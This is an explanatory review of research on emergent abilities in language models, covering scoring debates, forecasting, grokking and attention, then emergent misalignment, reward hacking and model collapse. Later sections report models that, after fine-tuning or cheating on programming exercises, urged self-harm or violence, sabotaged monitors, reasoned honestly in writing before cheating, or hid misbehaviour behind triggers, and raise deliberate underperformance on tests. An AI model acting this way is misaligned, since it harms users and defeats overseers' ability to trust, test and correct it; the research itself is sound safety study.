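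In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) dispute how much the rescoring achieved. They argue that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to grade arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 needs only one correction but is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some results on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest. The first objection matters less to someone looking for early signs of progress than to someone who needs correct sums, because a model that gets three digits out of four is plainly closer to adding than one that gets none.

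Berti and colleagues list tasks on which scores still jump under partial-credit metrics, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The translation evidence uses BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU is itself a sharp metric, which weakens the translation example.

Comparing models by training loss instead of size gives stronger evidence. Size is a poor measure of what a model has learned. LLaMA-13B, a Meta model trained on more and better text, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got nearly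 the same scores, whatever their size.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), every model scored at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 11%, on a geometric average. As loss fell further, scores rose gradually.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold, but the Brier score improved before it. This could be an early warning, or it could mean very little, because a model can lower (improve) its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to one option at random has an expected score of 1.5, while one that gives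 each option 25% scores 0.75.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the take-off on MMLU persists when measured by the probability of the right answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a far more artificial setting. Larger models learned to recall earlier sequences after fewer training examples than smaller models, but nearly all of them did so at about the same loss.

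Loss can still miss differences in ability, because it is an average over the text on which researchers measure it. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues further trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter English model to adapt it to Basque. One copy trained only on Basque, and the other on Basque with 20% English mixed in. Both reached the same loss on Basque text. Yet the copy trained with some English improved by eight points on a set of multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. Training on Basque alone had destroyed its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

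The many jumps that seemed to come at once may largely have been one improvement, in learning from examples in the prompt, that showed up on many tests. Lu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues review, tested four model families on 22 tasks without putting solved examples in the prompt, and nearly all the emergent abilities disappeared. The models in that study are now several generations old, so this explains the original graphs better than it explains current systems.

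### The part played by luck

A weakness of nearly all these graphs is that each point usually represents a single training run. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the size stays the same and only the seed changes.

In one study, researchers trained small models from 200 random seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either scored well because they had learned a method that worked on longer numbers or scored poorly because they had not. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did their average score.

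For example, suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%. If the chance of success rises from 45% to 55% between one model size and the next, the average score rises only from about 43% to 52%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size could therefore get a sudden jump, a fairly smooth line or a fall, depending on luck. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds in their data that gave emergent curves and others that gave nearly straight ones.

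The two groups remained under continuous metrics, so the difference between a model that has the ability and one that lacks it isn't an effect of scoring. There was also a real threshold at three layers. Models with fewer layers never learned to handle longer numbers, whatever the seed, and the successful group appeared abruptly at three. Most runs succeeded only in considerably deeper models, so someone with a single run per size would have put the threshold too high.

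Nobody can afford to train a large language model hundreds of times, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this by scrambling the final layers of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A model three times larger reached that level at 10%. Because guessing gives 25%, a score near zero means that a model isn't producing valid answers. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model has learned the format of the test, and is little evidence of what it knows about law or history.

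According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. This fits Zhao's account, since averaging over many models would smooth out individual jumps. But averaging would also smooth out real thresholds that lie at different sizes in different model families, so the result can't show that any particular developer will see a smooth curve.

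### What complexity science would count

All of this concerns test scores, and Krakauer and colleagues argue that no score, however sudden, can show emergence in the scientific sense. They list five conditions and would use the word when at least some of them hold:

1. **Scaling:** adding more of the same parts produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and the new state lends itself to a new description.
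3. **Compression:** the system forms compact internal representations and uses them to work better.
4. **Novel bases:** it develops a small internal "alphabet" from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
5. **Generalization:** what it gains from one task carries over to different ones.

The jumps in test scores look most like the second condition, and people often compare them to water freezing. Krakauer and colleagues think the comparison is poor because temperature is one number, whereas the "scale" on these graphs stands for billions of interdependent weights and a vast body of human writing. A sudden improvement is also not enough to show emergence, since a program can start working when its author adds the last missing line.

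They want evidence from inside the network because they distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" systems. A language model is a knowledge-in system, so good performance may just mean that training has fitted it well to human text. To show more than that, researchers have to find a simpler structure inside the network that accounts for the behaviour.

Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found what looked like an internal map of the board, although a later study described it as a collection of separate rules of thumb. Berti and colleagues report firmer evidence of internal structure from Yang and colleagues, who found parts of several language models that turn words into abstract symbols, detect the pattern among the symbols and convert the result back into a word. A simple decoder identified the symbols with over 98% accuracy, even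 for words it hadn't been trained on. Four older GPT-2 models lacked a robust version of this mechanism and did badly on the same problems.

The criticism does more to correct the use of the word "emergent" than to address the worry that abilities will appear without warning. A company may still need to know whether its next model will be able to write malicious software, whatever that ability is called. But the criticism also rules out the common argument that a jump on a graph shows the network has reorganised itself into something new.

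### Forecasting abilities from smaller models

A second paper with Rylan Schaeffer as first author found that abilities are hard to forecast even with better metrics, so scoring is not the whole problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks to find where the link between performance and compute breaks down.

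On a science test called ARC Challenge, the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it might write, tracked compute closely for about 90% of the questions, with a correlation above 0.75. The next step in scoring compares the correct answer with the wrong ones on offer, and after that step only 40% of the questions were still that predictable. Suppose that as a model grows, the correct answer's probability rises from 1% to 2% while a wrong answer's rises from 0.5% to 3%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it has become better at producing the correct answer. To forecast the score, researchers must therefore also forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers. The Brier score depends on these too, so switching to it doesn't restore the lost predictability.

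An average can also hide progress. Wu and Lo, also in the survey by Berti and colleagues, sorted exam questions by difficulty. As models grew, they at first got worse at the hard questions and better at the easy ones. These trends cancelled out, so the average score looked flat until both groups were improving, and then it rose sharply. Wu and Lo fitted the groups separately and forecast the rise better than standard methods did.

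Snell and colleagues tackled the hardest case, in which every existing model is still at chance. They found that fine-tuning, meaning extra training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples shift the threshold further. They describe each curve by

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

where B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability takes off and A is how fast it then improves. They fine-tune small models on different numbers of examples, D, and fit a second formula for the way the threshold moves:

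E = k × (log D)^α + C

Finally, they extend that line back to the few examples that fit in an ordinary prompt, which lets them forecast when a model will have the ability without fine-tuning.

On four benchmarks, the method located the take-off point to within 0.1 units of loss, and in some cases it worked for models trained with four times as much compute as the models used to make the forecast. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the compute behind large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about 18 months, which is useful notice. However, Snell and colleagues validated the method on abilities that larger models were already known to have. The method also requires a few hundred examples of the task, so someone has to think of the ability before they can forecast it.

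Pimpale and colleagues forecast the benchmark scores of AI agents by date. One of their methods predicts how highly users will rate the best model at a given date, then converts that rating into a benchmark score. On past data, its typical error was about 10 percentage points. For January 2026, it forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, of 54% for agents with a simple scaffold and 87% for those with the best available. The gap between these forecasts is about three times the typical error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had already scored 33% with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. A better scaffold can thus nearly double a finished model's score without any change to the model, and a graph of scores against training compute would not predict that gain.

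Even a sharp threshold can be predictable. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. A model learned almost none of the facts when the biographies were below a certain share of the mixture, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, but learned them readily above that share. The transition appeared in the loss, so the scoring method didn't create it. The frequency at which a model starts to learn a fact falls with model size according to a simple power law, which Gu and colleagues confirmed on facts from Wikipedia. A forecaster who knew the formula and the training data could therefore predict where the jump would occur.

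The stricter definition of emergence in the *International AI Safety Report* assumes full information about the training setup. The original graphs can't show that an ability meets this definition, because they relied on a few scores from a few models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The evidence best supports the view that scoring and gaps between model sizes created many of the early jumps, that some thresholds are real, and that forecasting works over short distances for abilities people have already thought to measure.

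### From unforeseen to uncontrollable

Whether an ability was unforeseen depends on what forecasters knew, not on whether people can control the system once they have it. GPT-3's developers, for example, discovered that it could add by testing the finished model, which they could retrain, restrict or switch off as easily as before.

Surprise weakens control when it leaves people too little time to respond. A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can add safeguards or withhold the model. If attackers find it after release, the developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knows every task a language model can perform from a prompt. A test suite covers only the tasks somebody thought to include.

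Smooth progress isn't very reassuring by itself. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presented the mirage result under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That claim goes much further than the experiments, which showed smooth curves on particular tasks after researchers had chosen a suitable metric. The harsh metric is also sometimes the one that matters. Suppose breaking into a computer network takes 10 steps and a single failure ends the attempt. A model that completes each step 80% of the time breaks in on 11% of its attempts, and one that manages 95% does so on 60%. The arithmetic is the same as for the 10-token answer, but here the jump in the success rate means a jump in real harm. Snell and colleagues make the more general point that what policymakers care about may itself be all-or-nothing.

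Measuring the separate steps would still give a warning. When a model succeeds at each step 50% of the time, only about one attack in a thousand succeeds, but the model has clearly made progress. A defender who tracks the steps has much more time to prepare than one who counts only successful break-ins.

All these methods also depend on a model doing as well as it can on a test. That was a safe assumption when GPT-3 was tested on three-digit sums. If a later model recognised a test and deliberately underperformed, its score would stay flat while its ability grew, and neither more questions nor a smoother metric would reveal the growth.

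## Experiments on how abilities and unplanned behaviour appear in training

A test score measures only a network's output. Researchers can learn more by saving copies of the network throughout training and comparing their internal workings. In small networks, this has sometimes revealed the exact mechanism behind a sudden jump in the score.

### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues described the first well-known case in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of all possible division problems modulo 97, with their answers. In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers start again from zero after 96, just as 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 5 comes after 4.

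Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all of the problems in its training half right, but it had only memorised them. On the other half, which it had not seen, it showed almost no progress for 100,000 steps. Then it began to improve, and after about a million steps it got nearly all of those right too. Power and colleagues called this late, sudden generalisation "grokking".

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained one on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Its accuracy on the other sums jumped to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

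The finished network adds by rotation. On a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks, a turn of *a* marks followed by a turn of *b* marks ends at *a* + *b*, and numbers over the limit wrap round by themselves. The network turns each number into angles, combines them with standard trigonometric identities, and scores every possible answer *c*. In simplified form, the score is

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

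where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, like five dials turning at different speeds. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is correct, so the right answer scores 5. A single dial would be unreliable. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. With all five, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They tested how well the parts of the output at the five frequencies did alone, and how well the rest did on the training sums. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000 epochs, it gradually built the rotation method, while its test performance stayed poor.

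The jump came during a clean-up that lasted until about epoch 14,000. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, a training rule that constantly pulls weights towards zero. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorised answers do, so once it worked, weight decay removed the memorised answers. These had apparently been causing errors on new sums.

The network therefore made steady progress for thousands of epochs that the test score didn't show. But the measures that do show it depend on five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in the finished network, so someone watching the first run wouldn't have known what to measure. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't predict when the test score will jump.

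Grokking also depends heavily on the training setup. It disappeared when Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, or when they removed weight decay without replacing it with a similar constraint. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights.

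### Learning where to look

In another kind of jump, a language model gains an ability while it is still learning to fit its training data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces several of these jumps to attention, the mechanism that moves information between the words of a text.

A unit called an attention head gives each earlier token a weight and takes in information from each in proportion to its weight. In "Ann lent Tom a pen, and Tom thanked", a head that helps predict the next word would put most of its weight on "Ann". An attention pattern is sparse when a few tokens get nearly all the weight.

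Baherwani and colleagues used Pythia, a public family of language models with 154 saved checkpoints for each training run. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, the model is given a sequence, then the same sequence without its last item, and has to supply that item. They defined the point of emergence as the first checkpoint at which the right token is the model's most likely output. They found it by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints, which works because a model that had learned the answer didn't lose it.

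All 20 models at the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models were faster on average. The seed therefore affects both whether and when an ability appears. The probability of the right token also jumped, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the result. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a jump between two of them could have taken ten steps or several hundred.

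To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint before each jump with the first one after it. They gave both the same text, then replaced the earlier model's attention patterns with the later model's, one head at a time. They then replaced the patterns of the 16 heads that had helped most, all at once. With these replacements, the earlier model gave the right answer with most of the later model's confidence, although its parameters hadn't changed.

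In the repetition task, the model needed two of these heads, one that attended to the previous token and another that attended to the item it had to copy. The earlier model could evidently do most of what the task required except attend to the right tokens. The method also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and identifying which of two people a sentence refers to.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads for their effect on a particular example, so some improvement was to be expected. More impressively, different examples of the repetition task involved many of the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of heads overlapped nearly five times as much as random sets would. The jumps for different examples came at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more smoothly.

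Natural language has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. In their linear-map task, the model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. Each output bit's three input bits stay the same throughout training, but the model has to learn which they are.

There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and knowing only two of the right three doesn't help predict the output, because the third reverses it half the time. The loss therefore stays flat for long periods and drops when the model finds a correct set. In one run, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads that had spread their attention almost evenly came to focus on the right bits, and the error on one output bit fell to zero. Runs with other seeds learned the output bits in a different order.

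The flat periods disappeared when Baherwani and colleagues biased the heads towards the correct bits from the start. In a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, a model learned the task in under 1,000 steps with this bias, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it. More heads also made learning faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, which would help explain why larger models tend to acquire abilities sooner.

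This task is an extreme case, since a partly correct guess about language usually gets some reward. But it shows that an ordinary search can produce a sudden jump without any mysterious change in the system as a whole.

### A known cause and an unknown date

A jump can have an identifiable cause and still come at a random time. When someone opens a combination lock by trial and error, entering the right combination opens it, but how long that takes depends on the order of the attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of learning a needed attention pattern in every thousand steps. Half of all runs would learn it within about 7,000 steps, but 12% would still lack it after 20,000. Even a forecaster who knew these odds exactly could not predict when the next run would jump.

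"Random" here means that the timing of the jump depends on the seed, so repeating the run exactly would repeat the jump. This comes close to the stricter definition of emergence in the *International AI Safety Report*, because full information about the setup doesn't help much if training the model is the only way to learn what a particular seed will do.

Still, a developer who can't predict when an ability will appear can test each checkpoint and stop the run. Chance may also matter less than these experiments suggest, since every model at the two largest sizes learned the repetition task. Baherwani and colleagues studied only simple abilities in models with under a billion parameters. Frontier models may learn such abilities reliably but still depend on luck to learn much harder ones. Nobody has trained enough frontier models from different seeds to find out.

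### Bad code and malicious advice

The researchers in these experiments wanted the ability that appeared, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found behaviour that nobody had asked for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called "emergent misalignment". Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, report that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

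*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear in the control models, which were trained on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the effect, and the context determined whether the model was learning to help a teacher or to sabotage a user who trusted it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars recommended bank robbery to a user who needed money. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones.

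The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a score in this case, which rules out the explanation that it merely copies the malice in its training examples. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

The rate of misaligned answers varies widely between experiments. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. In another experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time.

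Domingues and colleagues explain why such figures are hard to compare. Many studies use fewer than 50 questions, and the rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. A damaged model may also give a harmful answer because it has become less competent. The team built a larger test with 3,202 items and applied it to eight models and 13 training sets. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the test prompts alone didn't cause the effect. Models with the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways.

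### A villain or a pattern in the data

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal signals into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of content. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened them.

The feature with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, while weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Some misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

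In their explanation, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate a character who would give such advice, because doing so reduces the loss. That character also tends to behave badly in other ways. The teaching control fits this account, since a tutor who writes flawed code for a lesson isn't a malicious character.

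Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text related to the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

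Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model simply switches to an evil character. They represented each prompt by the signals it produces in the original model and measured its distance from the average of the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious when the test prompt was closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. When a model was instead told to act evil, there was no consistent relation between the two.

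The rate of misaligned answers also changed sharply when Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its substance. No single internal direction accounted for the behaviour. In the model trained on medical advice, removing its own "misalignment direction" reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%.

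These results count against the idea that a single evil character takes over everywhere, but not against the idea that some characters become more likely in situations resembling the training data. Li and colleagues overstate how predictable the effect is. They averaged the answers to groups of up to 20 similar prompts and reported the result for each model's best-performing layer, and both choices tend to raise a correlation. A correlation also shows only which prompts will be affected more than others, so it could be perfect even if the most affected prompt produced a malicious answer only once in a thousand attempts.

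### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test, is a more realistic danger than training on thousands of malicious answers. Few developers would train a product that way, but ordinary reinforcement learning can produce reward hacking by accident. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's own programming exercises became misaligned on unrelated tests.

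In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with public models. They created programming exercises with three exploitable flaws. In one version, they described the flaws to the model and told it not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described the flaws, then gave it no hints during the exercises.

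With hints, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, despite the instruction. With only the articles, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The four Olmo runs gave misaligned responses in about 6% to 13% of cases, averaged over six tests.

These averages combine very different results. The model from the most misaligned run gave misaligned responses 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague, but only 2.5% of the time on questions from Betley and colleagues. The framing test accounts for more than four-fifths of that run's average. Comparison models that did the same exercises without the flaws also became slightly more misaligned, so the effect of cheating in that run is less certain. When Golechha and colleagues combined the articles with the hints, the largest model learned to cheat and became less misaligned.

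Wang and colleagues also got a mixed result. Models that learned to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Reward hacking can therefore lead to wider misbehaviour, but the kind and amount can vary.

Golechha and colleagues also found that some models reasoned in writing as though they were solving the exercise honestly, then cheated, which is a problem for anyone who monitors that reasoning. This happened more often when training penalised the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, although such a penalty might seem like a safeguard.

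### Early warning and repair

A model's internal activity can sometimes reveal a problem before its answers do. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples in different proportions. The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, though the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in the reward-hacking model that had scored zero on the main test.

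As with grokking, the researchers knew what to look for, since they had chosen the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. In a harder test, they ranked features only by their activity on the fine-tuning data, without using the misalignment questions. The toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still in the top 100. This is promising because a person could inspect 100 features, though they would still have to recognise which ones mattered.

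Internal signs may also prove less reliable in other models. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models through fine-tuning, and found that previously reported internal signs didn't consistently track behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether present methods can catch the critical failures that behavioural tests miss.

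Checking the training data could catch some problems even earlier, but in October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that model-written data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model trained on it.

Repairing a misaligned model seems easier. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though the misalignment came from training on code. However, Rao and colleagues found that apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some repairs only hide the misalignment, so the model passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

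### What this implies for frontier models

Experiments with deliberate fine-tuning show that training can spread misbehaviour far beyond the subject of the training data, but they give little evidence of how often ordinary training does so. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary human-written data, they saw broad misalignment only if the training had made the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned.

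They also found that an internal version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users without being asked. Nobody had intended this or known about it. The behaviour was serious but confined to a few areas, unlike the generally malicious behaviour in the fine-tuning experiments.

The word "emergent" adds little in research on emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues require only that fine-tuning increase misaligned behaviour outside the subject it covered, and that the cause not be a loss of competence. Unlike the usual definition of an emergent ability, theirs doesn't mention model size or surprise, and it describes a model that generalised in a way nobody intended.

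The complexity-science meaning of emergence would fit better if a few internal features predicted the behaviour across many models. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this, since the toxic-persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models they examined from the misaligned ones. Li and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether any such description holds for all training data.

A malicious answer does not show that a model has goals of its own. A model that tells people short of money to rob a bank may only be continuing a kind of text it has learned. Tests in which a model can act against its overseers bear more directly on autonomy. In the runs for which Golechha and colleagues listed detailed results, cheating models disrupted a monitor in 1% to 18% of attempts. To show that a model has its own goals, researchers would have to find that it kept working towards the same goal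 across different tasks, without having been assigned that goal.

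## Experiments with models trained on their own outputs

In the experiments described so far, models learned from data that researchers had chosen. To test what happens when a system builds on its own outputs, researchers instead train each model on what an earlier one wrote, played or solved. Some of these loops have ended in gibberish, and one produced a program that beat a champion chess engine.

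### How a model forgets

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step, so lower is better. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write a continuation for every block. They trained the next model on those continuations, and each later model on the output of the one before it.

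The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled but recognisable sentences about architecture. The ninth-generation model, given the same passage, produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The average decline was milder than this suggests. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in an earlier version of the experiment, perplexity rose, fell back and settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, and this probably made rare material disappear faster. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for twice as many epochs.

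A bell curve shows the mechanism with exact numbers. Suppose that a "model" is just an estimate of the curve's mean and of its variance, which measures spread. Each generation draws n numbers from the previous generation's curve and refits the curve by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the values that make the sample most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because that mean lies in the middle of the sample, the distances come out slightly too short. In the formula that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give for a single fit, the estimate is too low by a factor of (n − 1)/n on average. Repeating the fit gives

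expected variance after t generations = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples, every generation multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, and after 100 generations about 37% is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the runs still collapse. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a quantity that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of where it started. After 100 generations, a typical run has lost almost two-thirds of its variance, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average from falling.

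Collapse of this kind is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They also calculate how long a word survives if each model simply copies the word frequencies in its sample. A word that occurs m times in the original text has at least this chance of surviving k generations:

1 − exp(−m/k)

A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 generations. One that occurs only once is more likely than not to be gone after two.

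### Keeping the old data

Most of these experiments discarded the old data after each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared discarding the old data with keeping it. Small language models were trained on a collection of children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model was trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. The loss on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when the old stories were discarded, but stayed level or fell when they were kept.

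When the stories were replaced but the synthetic collection grew as large as the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly, so more training text was only part of the explanation.

They proved the corresponding result for linear regression, in which a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's error, then after n generations

error with replacement = c × n

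error with accumulation = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always less than 1.65c

The difference comes from each new batch's share of the training data. With replacement, every model keeps all the random error of the previous one and adds its own. With accumulation, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the data, so it shifts the fit by only 1/i of its random error. Its contribution to the squared error is therefore proportional to 1/i², and the sum of these contributions stays bounded however many generations are trained.

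| Data for each new model | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 10c | 100c |
| Latest output only, growing amount | about 2.9c | about 5.2c |
| Original data plus all later output | about 1.5c | about 1.6c |

Even with a limit on the error, the models may not improve and can still lose information. In a version with pictures of faces, replacement eventually produced the same face over and over. Accumulation preserved the main differences, such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared and the error still rose slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories, so the fixed outside data that protected the models in that experiment didn't have to come from humans.

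### What later studies add

A model trained repeatedly on its own outputs can avoid collapse without outside data if each generation produces enough text. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove that the sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of generations. If it doubles each generation, the final error in their bell-curve example is twice the first model's, but after 30 doublings the sample would be about a billion times its original size.

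Turgeman and Tirer studied a setting closer to training on the web, where new human and synthetic data arrive mixed and nobody can tell them apart. They prove that the estimate eventually converges to the truth with any fixed share of fresh real data, as long as the old data stay in the pool. Convergence can be very slow, though. If 90% of each batch is synthetic, the number of rounds in this setup must grow about 32-fold to halve the squared error of the mean, compared with twofold when all the data are real.

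Other work sounds much more pessimistic. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data are insufficient, and *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results partly answer a different question from Turgeman and Tirer's. A small share of data from a source that stays flawed can cause an error that more of the same mixture won't remove, whereas in Turgeman and Tirer's loop the source improves as real data come in.

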